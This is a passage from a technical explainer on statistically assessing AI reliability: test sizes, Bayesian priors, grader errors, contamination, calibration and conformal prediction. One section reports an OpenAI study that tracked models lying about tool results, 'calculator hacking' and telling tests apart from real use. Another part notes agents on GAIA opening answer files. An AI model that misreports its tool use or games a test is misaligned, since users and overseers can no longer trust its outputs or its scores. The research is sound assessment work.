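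Test sets for language models have the same problem, because they often contain many prompts written from one template. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average cluster size and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. If AdvBench's 520 prompts fell into clusters of ten with a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 274 independent prompts, too few for a clean result to meet the 1% limit. The correction is approximate, but clustering always makes a clean result easier to get by luck. If an expert tries a hundred attacks on a model and adapts each one to the previous answer, Kaur counts them as one trial.

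Kaur also describes a case where the meaning of a result depends on whether prompts or responses are counted. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older language model, reported that 4 of 328 prompts had led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The published figures give a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that lead to such a response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

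The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test set, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the whole population of similar questions.

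Suppose a model answers 200 questions ten times each, and always gets the same 160 right and the same 40 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is 80%, with practically no uncertainty, because further runs would give the same result. Its generalized accuracy is uncertain by about 5.5 percentage points either way, because another 200 questions might have been easier or harder. Treating the 2,000 answers as independent would give an error of about 1.8 points, which is too large for benchmark accuracy and too small for generalized accuracy. Assessing future use requires generalized accuracy, and adding questions improves that estimate much more than repeating them.

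Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and recommend a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's ability. It gave narrower error bars for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, but requires more assumptions about how the questions vary. It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary on the agency's website, gives the example of two sets of reasoning tasks on which models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. On judging whether arguments were valid, they were less consistent across attempts at the same question. Some pairs of models also differed significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not in generalized accuracy, so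 a model at the top of a leaderboard may be no better than lower-ranked models on new questions.

### What earlier evidence can add

The plans so far ignore anything the assessor knew about the model before the test. Bayesian methods use that knowledge. The assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But a full prior needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone has evidence for that much detail. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that details invented to complete the prior can strongly affect the conclusion when the data contain few or no failures.

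Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement, such as "I am 80% confident that the miss rate is at most 0.1%". Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the final claim. If the scan model then makes no misses, the worst case puts 80% of the probability at a miss rate of exactly 0.1% and 20% just above the 1% limit. After n scans without a miss, the network's confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least

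0.8 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.99ⁿ).

Confidence in the network reaches 95% after 173 scans, compared with 299 under the zero-failure plan. Starting at 90% confidence would reduce the number to 83, and starting at 50% would raise it to 326. These figures are not strictly comparable with the 299, because the 95% here is a degree of belief about this model, while in the zero-failure plan it is the reliability of the procedure.

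Prior confidence in a model can increase the number of tests needed if the model makes a mistake. Zhao and colleagues' method for tests with failures also requires the lowest failure rate that is realistic for such a system. If that rate is 0.01% for the scan model, one miss raises the number of scans needed from 173 to 621, which is more than the 473 required with no prior evidence. The worst case now assumes that a good model would hardly ever miss a scan, so a single miss is strong evidence that the model is not good.

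The method is therefore most useful when the prior confidence is high and well founded. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this confidence on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be as good as their developers had hoped. For self-driving cars, they expect much of the confidence to come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. An opaque model on its own provides little such evidence. Good results at other hospitals would be relevant, but the hospital network would have to judge how similar those hospitals were to its own.

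Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the most conservative prior for one claim may not be the most conservative for another, so an assessor cannot work it out once and reuse it. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that even assessors who try to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions if their logs record when a vehicle's safety monitor was wrong but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm.

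### When a perfect record lowers confidence

Bayesian methods can also account for doubt about whether the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao treat both the failure rate and the probability that one failure is followed by another as unknown. In the extreme case, every test has the same outcome as the first. A scan model with a 1% miss rate would then have a 99% chance of passing, whether it was tested on 299 scans or 299,000.

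If an assessor thinks it even slightly possible that the test results are correlated, a long run without failures will eventually reduce their confidence in the model. Suppose the lowest miss rate the assessor can justify assuming for a scan model is 0.1%. At that rate, the model would complete 10,000 independent scans without a miss only about once in 22,000 attempts. A perfect record is much more likely if the scans were all alike and easy, or if the graders overlooked the misses, so the assessor should start to suspect the test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that a few isolated failures can even lead to more confidence than none, because they are evidence that the tests do not all pass or fail together.

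The outcome is different if the system might have no faults, since a fault-free system would also produce a perfect record. Salako and Zhao give the example of a simple nuclear protection system that an assessor is 70% confident contains no faults. Testing without failures then never reduces confidence in the system, but confidence levels off. It can never exceed about 93% if the assessor also sees a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated. Salako and Zhao do not think the software of self-driving cars could be fault-free, because it relies on machine learning, and the same is presumably true of the scan model. This is a reason to spend some of the effort on varying the scans and checking the graders, as well as on adding more scans.

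### Testing until the model passes

The 5% risk of accepting a bad model applies to one attempt. If a model has a miss rate of exactly 1% and its developer repeats the 299-scan test with a fresh sample after each failure, the chance of passing within ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the developer reports only the successful attempt, the network cannot tell that the perfect score is weak evidence.

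Adding more scans to a failed test is a less obvious version of the same mistake. A team might plan for 299 scans with no misses, see one miss, extend the test to 473 scans with one miss allowed, and then extend it again to 628 scans after a second miss. Each plan is valid if the team chooses it in advance, but using them one after another gives a model at the limit a 9.3% chance of passing, almost twice the intended risk. *CORE-RL* recommends adding tests only while certification still looks feasible. This saves effort, but the stated confidence holds only if the assessor uses a rule designed for checking results repeatedly, such as the sequential or anytime-valid tests.

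Developers also test many candidates and keep the best. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) considers 101 thresholds for each kind of rule that lets a language model stop reasoning early to save money. For each candidate, it calculates how likely a result that good would be if the candidate were exactly at the risk limit. It then arranges the tests so that the chance of certifying any unsafe candidate stays below a chosen level. A simple way to do this is to divide the 5% risk by the number of candidates. With ten scan models, each would be allowed a 0.5% risk and need 528 scans without a miss instead of 299. The same correction works for a developer who wants up to ten attempts and agrees to that number beforehand.

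Raising the limit after the test can also turn a failure into a pass. A model that misses three of 299 urgent scans has a confidence bound of 2.6%, which fails the 1% limit but would satisfy a limit of 3%. If the network can change the limit this way, almost any model will pass.

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues adjust the model's own cut-off after the test, setting the age threshold just above the highest age that the software estimated for any under-age person in the test, so that it always passes. They warn that this could make reliability claims more optimistic than if the threshold were chosen in advance. The worry seems unnecessary for their exact rule, because if the faces are a random sample, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds p is still (1 − p)ⁿ. A weak model also passes, but with more false alarms. In their simulation with 600 under-age faces, the threshold ended up at 26.9 years,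 and the software flagged 29% of the adults. The guarantee no longer holds if a developer tries several thresholds and picks the one with the best combination of results.

Reporting the best of many metrics has a similar effect. If a developer compares a new model with an old one on 20 independent measures, and the two are equally good, there is a 64% chance that at least one measure will show a "significant" improvement at the 5% level. Requiring a pass on every measure rejects more bad models but also more good ones. A model with a 97% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 74% chance of passing them all.

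Testers can avoid most of these problems by writing down the measures, sample size, limit and stopping rule before the test, and by reporting every attempt. Kaur recommends that developers register such plans publicly and publish the exact numbers of tests and failures. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both numbers, and no information on how closely the tests were related.

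## Drawing and scoring tests that resemble real use

The plan of 299 scans without a miss is valid only if the scans are a random sample from the operational profile. Suppose the scan model misses 0.4% of large bleeds and 10% of small ones, and small bleeds make up 5% of urgent scans. The chance that it misses a randomly chosen urgent scan is then 0.95 × 0.4% + 0.05 × 10%, or 0.88%. A random sample tends to contain both kinds of bleed in these proportions, so the miss rate on it tends to be close to 0.88%. If the test scans are chosen in another way, the model's miss rate on them may be different, and the formulas give a bound on that rate instead.

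### Random samples and their substitutes

The hospital network can easily draw a random sample because it keeps a record of every scan. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) describes the same arrangement for X-rays. If a hospital's X-rays change little from year to year, all those it takes in one year can serve as a random sample, but only of that hospital's X-rays.

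Most image collections have no such record. Their creators choose categories and fill each one with pictures from search engines or their own cameras, which statisticians call quota sampling. Goldman and Tsotsos list four conditions for trusting the results. The categories must explain which images were likely to be included, the choice within each category must be close to random, and the true size of each category must be known. The model must also do equally well on images that nobody would have collected, which is practically impossible to check. They conclude that test sets have little statistical foundation and that assessors should examine how models reach their decisions. Their criticism is fair for test sets gathered from the web, but it seems too strong for a hospital with complete records. Examining how a model reaches its decisions is also hard when the model is opaque.

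| Source of tests | What the results can estimate |
|---|---|
| Random sample of real use | The failure rate in use, for failures common enough to appear |
| Stratified sample (a set number from each group), reweighted to match use | The same, with a more precise rate for small groups |
| Hand-built suite | The failure rate in situations its builders thought of, and changes in it between versions |
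| Adversarial prompts | Whether anyone can provoke a failure, and how easily |

Suppose the network tests the model on 500 large bleeds and 500 small ones, and the model misses 2 large bleeds and 50 small ones. The pooled miss rate of 5.2% would not apply to any real hospital. Weighting the groups by their shares of real use, 95% and 5%, gives 0.88%. Testing 1,000 random scans would estimate this overall rate almost as precisely, but only about 50 of them would show small bleeds, so the standard error of the miss rate for small bleeds would be 4.2 percentage points instead of 1.3. The weighted estimate is accurate only if the shares are. If small bleeds really made up 10% of urgent scans, the same results would imply a miss rate of 1.36%.

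Testers cannot reweight adversarial prompts in this way, because they choose prompts that are likely to cause failures and do not know how often similar prompts occur in use. Adversarial prompts are still the better tool for finding rare, severe failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its sampling method at behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages.

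### Replaying real conversations with a new model

A chatbot's developer has records of real use, but they show people talking to the previous model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study that OpenAI published in June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used such records to test a new model. They picked user messages at random from past conversations, cut each conversation off after the chosen message, and had the new model write the next reply. Other language models then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned disallowed or sensitive content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing facts or lying about the results of a tool. The researchers used the share of replies with each misbehaviour to forecast its rate after release, then checked the forecasts by running the same graders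 on real conversations with the released model.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, so its results apply most directly to the remaining traffic.

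The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so they could not have fitted the new forecasts to the results. However, they did not make the new forecasts entirely before release. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

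### How the forecasts turned out

One rival method was OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of one kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six errors concerned extremist content, where no model had failed on any prompt and the prompts therefore could not show a change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

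The simulation had more difficulty outperforming the assumption that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were closer to the actual rates than the previous model's rates were in 11 of the 20 categories, and it showed no overall advantage (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Before release, an assessor does not know which categories will change by that much.

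A few of the forecasts show how much the quality varied. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. Researchers forecast that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common. If the limit had been 10 per 100,000, an assessor relying on the forecast would have accepted a model whose rate was three and a half times the limit. The forecast came from a sample of roughly 200,000 conversations, so chance is very unlikely to explain the error. The median forecast was off by a factor of only 1.5, but an assessor cannot tell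 in advance which forecasts will be far off.

Replaying conversations can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody had thought to count. In a retrospective test, the researchers' automated audit of simulated replies from GPT-5.1, the model that introduced calculator hacking, found the behaviour and would have done so before release. This is encouraging, though the evidence covers only one, fairly common behaviour.

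### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because people talk to the new model differently, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any gap between those results and GPT-5.4's real rates had to come from the simulation.

The simulation caused most of the largest errors, apparently including the one for calculator hacking. Without the simulation's flaws, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated test replies with different software from the real product's, a mismatch they have since corrected. Changes in the conversations had a smaller effect, but the models were successive ones with similar abilities. Users will ask a model with new abilities for things that appear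 in no old conversation.

Rates also changed while a single model was in service. The typical weekly variation was larger than the typical change between models, although updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations. An assessor might also leave a margin below the threshold, because even an accurate rate for one week may not hold the next.

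Models that act through tools are harder to simulate, because a test on live systems could cause the harm it is meant to predict. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, the researchers had another language model imitate the tools, using the original session, a copy of the code from the time, and examples of earlier tool responses. When a model was shown a real and a simulated session and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to guessing. When the imitating model lacked these materials, the figure was 11.6%. OpenAI has since used the method on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for severe misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

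### Telling tests from real use

Because a model's awareness of being evaluated could distort the results, the researchers measured how recognisable their simulation was. They showed complete conversations to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was real or an evaluation. The copies labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of conversations from conventional tests. The copies relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

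The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognized a test. GPT-5.2 wrote that it was undergoing an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones, and 26.8% of tests for scheming. It reasoned about how it was being overseen or graded in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of simulated ones, and between 0.84% and 76% of conventional tests, depending on the type. These measures would not detect recognition that the model did not write down.

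### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside assessors rarely have access to a company's conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI found that predictions were worst where current use has moved furthest from WildChat, especially for technical and agentic misbehaviour. With a typical error this large, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 could easily mean a real rate of 4 or 24. Such forecasts are useful for spotting large problems but too imprecise for most acceptance thresholds.

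### When the grader makes mistakes

All these rates are based on what the graders flagged. The researchers used the same graders before and after release, so a forecast could match the measured outcome even if both were wrong.

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 replies, so a test of 100,000 replies contains 100 harmful ones. A grader that catches them all but also flags 1% of the 99,900 good replies reports 1,099 failures, about eleven times the true number. A grader that never flags a good reply but misses half of the harmful ones reports 50. A grader with both faults reports 1,049, and only about one in 21 of those flags is correct.

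Mistakes of this kind affect the scan model too. Of the network's 40,000 scans a year, 38,000 are not urgent. If clerks wrongly record 1% of those as urgent, the test set will include 380 mislabelled scans alongside the 2,000 urgent ones. A model that flags every urgent scan and wrongly flags 10% of the others will leave 342 of the mislabelled scans unflagged, so it will appear to miss 14% of the 2,380 scans recorded as urgent.

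Wrong answer keys do similar damage. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, a customer-service test in which earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of 50 airline tasks. Removing those 24 tasks significantly raised the models' measured accuracy.

### Correcting the count

An assessor who knows how often the grader errs can correct for it. Let f be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the grader flags, and a the share of good outputs that it flags by mistake. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out in slightly different notation, the share of all outputs flagged is

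m = s × f + a × (1 − f), which gives f = (m − a) / (s − a).

For the grader with both faults, m is 1.049%, s is 50% and a is 1%, so f is 0.049/49, or 0.1%, which is the correct rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models. Comparing the grader's labels with human labels on a sample of outputs gives estimates of s and a.

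These estimates also have errors, which matter most when failures are rare. If people check 1,000 good replies and find that the grader flagged 10, the true rate of false flags, *a*, could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The corrected failure rate is 1.1% if *a* is 0.5%, but negative if *a* is 1.8%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) shows the same problem. For one catalogue of films, the researchers had only three hand-labelled examples of titles missing from it, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

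Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty from the hand-checked sample. They suggest starting with about ten examples of each kind, then adding more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty. For rare failures, this usually means checking many more good outputs.

It may be easier to check every flag by hand. In the chatbot example, people would read the 1,049 flagged replies and confirm 50 failures. This removes the false alarms, but they would still have to allow for failures the grader missed. If the grader had caught 100 of 200 known failures in a separate sample, the best estimate would be 50/0.5, or 100 failures. The uncertainty in its catch rate alone would give a range of about 88 to 116.

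Both methods assume that the grader errs as often in the test as in the hand-checked sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a classifier that judged whether two reviewers had made similar points. The classifier had correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, but none of those pairs came from two human reviewers. The paper describes it as plausible but untested that the error rates are the same for pairs from human reviewers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that one hand-checked sample can serve several models only if the grader's error rates are the same for all of them. This seems doubtful when a new model makes subtler mistakes than the old one. The correction also becomes unstable when s is close to a, because the grader then barely distinguishes failures from good outputs.

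### Test questions in the training data

A model may also do well on a test because it has seen the answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways this can happen. When developers collect training data from the web, they may pick up the test files or articles that discuss the questions. They may also fine-tune the model on similar questions and answers, or deliberately include the test to raise its score. If a model has memorised 40% of a test and fails on 1.5% of new questions, its measured failure rate will be about 0.9%, which would pass a 1% limit if the test were large enough.

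*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives direct evidence of memorised test questions from an experiment on four base models, which are language models before the training that turns them into assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and a question, and could keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then produced other questions from the same test with their answers, and reproduced a typing error. It recited 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA. When recited questions earned no credit, its average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of the four. The lower score may be too low, since the model could perhaps have solved some of the recited questions anyway, but it may also have memorised questions that it did not recite.

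Removing exact copies from the training data may still leave paraphrases and fragments of solutions, as *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out. An assessor also cannot rely on detecting leaks afterwards, because a review of 55 studies cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) found no consistently reliable detection method. New questions that the developer has never seen are safer. The hospital network could use scans taken after the developer finished training and exclude patients whose earlier scans were in the training set.

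Models with tools can find the answers during the test. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that the answers to GAIA, a test of general assistants, were in a file that the agents could open. In many cases, agents also went straight to websites that host the answers. The researchers have since closed both routes.

### Different results from the same input

A language model may succeed at a task once and fail the next time. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measured how often this happens by having 15 models each attempt 165 GAIA tasks and 26 τ-bench tasks five times. The researchers turned off random word choice wherever the developer allowed it, but small rounding differences and changes in server load can still alter a model's output. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises an earlier version of the study, which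 covered 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs.

The consistency score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, and a model's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs per task, five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The models' averages range from 0.55 to 0.87. Earlier accounts gave a range of 30% to 75%, using a formula that wrongly gave zero to every task with mixed results. The score does not measure competence, since a model that succeeded at only 16.7% of tasks scored 0.80, mostly by failing consistently. Using only five runs also slightly overstates the consistency of an inconsistent model, since a task with a 50% chance of success would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

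The acceptance plans remain valid when a model is inconsistent. If an assessor draws inputs at random and runs each one once, the expected share of failures equals the failure rate, whether the model always fails on the same inputs or fails unpredictably on all of them. But the difference matters after release. Suppose two models each succeed 90% of the time. One always fails on the same tenth of tasks, so its operator can find those tasks and give them to a person. The other has a 10% chance of failing on any task, so over ten attempts at the same task it has a 65% chance of failing at least once. An assessor needs repeated runs of the same task to tell the two models apart, and even five runs will rarely reveal a harmful answer that a prompt produces once in thousands of attempts.

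In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that consistency would stop mattering if failures were rare enough. For high-stakes, unsupervised work, they think this would require a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. The newest models in the study date from mid-2026, so its scores may understate what current models can do.

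Many of the models also did worse when given rephrased instructions with the same meaning. A test with one wording for each task samples the tasks people bring but misses the different ways they ask. Messages drawn at random from real use vary in both.

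## Checking a claim that the model's confidence is calibrated

A failure rate shows how often a model fails, but not which outputs are wrong. Many models attach a confidence score to each output. If an assessor can trust that score, people can take over the low-confidence cases and the assessor can calculate the remaining risk.

Suppose the scan model gives each scan a probability of being urgent, and leaves 34,000 of the network's 40,000 yearly scans unflagged. It gives 2,000 of these an average probability of 0.5% and the other 32,000 an average of 0.02%. If the probabilities are right, the unflagged scans include about 16 urgent ones (10 + 6.4), which is within the limit of 20. If a radiologist also checked the 2,000 doubtful scans straight away, only about six urgent scans would remain among the rest. But if urgent scans are three times as common in both groups as the probabilities imply,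 the model will miss about 49 a year, and about 19 will remain after the extra check.

Kläs and colleagues allow for a check of this kind on their stop-sign detector. If the detector misses a share p of signs, the check catches a share d of those misses, and a share o of all signs is outside the detector's range, the remaining risk is at most

p × (1 − o − d) + o.

If the check caught 85 of about 200 misses in testing, the assessor could claim with 99.99% confidence that it catches at least 30% of all misses. With 0.05% of signs out of range, this raises the highest miss rate that meets the 0.2% target from about 0.15% to 0.21%. This method needs only a count of the misses caught at one setting, but calibrated probabilities would let an assessor calculate the remaining risk for any cut-off.

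### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this as

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

If a model is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives at 80% confidence should be right. To check this, an assessor sorts test answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. A reliability diagram plots the share of right answers against average confidence. The points for a calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence.

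Here is a small example with ten answers.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Here it is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20, or 15 percentage points.

The Brier score needs no bins. The assessor squares the difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), then averages the squares. A lower score is better. The four right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one 0.81. The two right answers at 60% contribute 0.16 each and the three wrong ones 0.36 each. The total for the ten answers is 2.25, so the score is 0.225.

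The Brier score measures more than calibration. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) gives its standard breakdown as uncertainty − resolution + reliability, which in the example is 0.24 − 0.04 + 0.025. The uncertainty, 0.6 × 0.4, depends only on the overall accuracy of 60%. Resolution lowers the score for separating answers that are right 80% of the time from those that are right 40% of the time. Reliability, despite its name, is the penalty for gaps between confidence and accuracy.

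ECE depends on the choice of bins, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues note in *ConfidenceBench* (2026). Suppose half of a model's answers have 85% confidence and are right 95% of the time, and the other half have 81% confidence and are right 71% of the time. In a single bin from 80% to 90%, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 83%, so the ECE is zero. With bins narrow enough to separate the two groups, it is 10 points. It is therefore worth asking for more than one measure. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), a comparison of image models, repeated its analysis with the Brier score and several versions of ECE to confirm that its findings did not depend on the measure.

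### What a calibrated model can still get wrong

A model that always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling cases apart. If the scan model gave every scan a 5% chance of being urgent, it would match the actual frequency of urgent scans without helping to sort the queue. In the ten-answer example, a model that gave every answer 60% confidence would have an ECE of zero, but its Brier score of 0.24 would be worse than the overconfident model's 0.225.

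A model can also be calibrated over all users but miscalibrated for some groups. Answers given at 90% confidence could be right 97% of the time for four fifths of users and 62% of the time for the rest, since 0.8 × 97 + 0.2 × 62 = 90. The smaller group would get wrong answers nearly four times as often as the stated confidence implies, but a reliability diagram for all users would still show these answers as calibrated.

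ECE is also a poor guide to rare failures, because it measures gaps in percentage points. In the opening example, the model left three times as many urgent scans unflagged as its probabilities implied, but that error would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the ECE.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues made overconfidence in deep networks widely known. They compared a five-layer image classifier of 1990s design with a 110-layer one on pictures of 100 kinds of object. The deeper network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5 points, against 4.9 for the older one. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce its loss (the penalty it minimises) by making the network more confident. In one run, accuracy on new images kept improving while the probabilities got worse.

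Their remedy, temperature scaling, adjusts the confidence after training. A classifier's last layer gives each possible label k a score z, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of label k = exp(zₖ / T) / (sum of exp(zⱼ / T) over all labels j).

The temperature, T, is normally 1. The developer takes labelled examples that the model did not train on and picks the T that makes their correct labels most probable overall, without changing the model's weights. If the scores for "not urgent" and "urgent" are 4 and 0, the probabilities are 98.2% and 1.8% at a temperature of 1, and 88.1% and 11.9% at a temperature of 2.

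Temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 points. It did little for a classifier of news articles whose ECE was already below 1 point. A more flexible method with thousands of adjustable numbers overfitted and raised the 110-layer network's ECE to 25.5 points. *VOLTA* (2026) reviews later research which found that some newer image architectures are both accurate and well calibrated, and that scaled models can be less calibrated than earlier work reported.

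The method never changes which label has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same, but it can still change decisions. For example, a network that flags every scan with at least a 5% chance of being urgent would flag the scan above only after the adjustment. The assessor therefore has to measure misses and false alarms again. A single temperature also cannot fix opposite errors in two groups, such as the 97% and 62% above.

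### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain the usual procedure in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. Suppose the scan model chooses among "large bleed", "small bleed", "stroke" and "nothing urgent", and the sets must contain the right label 90% of the time.

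1. The network collects 999 scans that the model did not train on, with confirmed diagnoses.
2. For each scan, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the 900th smallest, because 90% of 999 + 1 is 900. Suppose this is 0.85.
4. For each new scan, it lists every label whose score would be at most 0.85, meaning every label with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives 60% to a large bleed, 25% to a small one, 10% to a stroke and 5% to nothing urgent, the set contains the two kinds of bleed.

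The guarantee requires the 999 scans and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A random sample from one source meets this condition. The new scan's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. In general, for n calibration cases and an error rate α, the probability that the set contains the right label is at least 1 − α and, if no scores are tied, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The guarantee holds however bad the model is, though a bad model produces large or uninformative sets.

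The 90% is an average over all possible calibration samples. Long-run coverage varies from one sample to another, and with 999 cases it follows a Beta(900, 100) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. Coverage is usually between 88% and 92%, and about half of all calibration samples give less than 90%. With 99 cases, the standard deviation is 3 points. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows on synthetic data that with only 100 cases, the average guarantee is a poor guide to the coverage a user will get. An assessor who wants 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90% can use a stricter cut-off, which with 999 cases is about the 915th smallest score instead of the 900th.

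The 90% is also an average over patients. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but possibly for none under 25. The problem is worse for the scan model, because 95% of scans are not urgent. If the model gave every scan a 95% probability of "nothing urgent", every set would contain only that label. Coverage would exceed the 90% target, but the sets would miss every urgent scan.

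Ideally the guarantee would hold for each patient. Barber and colleagues explain that this is impossible without assumptions about the data, unless the predictions are too wide to be meaningful. They also prove that even for the weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every possible subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients, an assessor can do essentially no better than demand 99.5% coverage overall, which usually makes the predictions very wide. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) continues work on stronger guarantees within these limits.

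Repeating the procedure separately for each group or each correct label can guarantee coverage for groups that the assessor names in advance, but it takes more data. The network handles only about 100 small bleeds a year, so after a year of data collection, coverage for them would still have a standard deviation of about 3 points.

### When the inputs change

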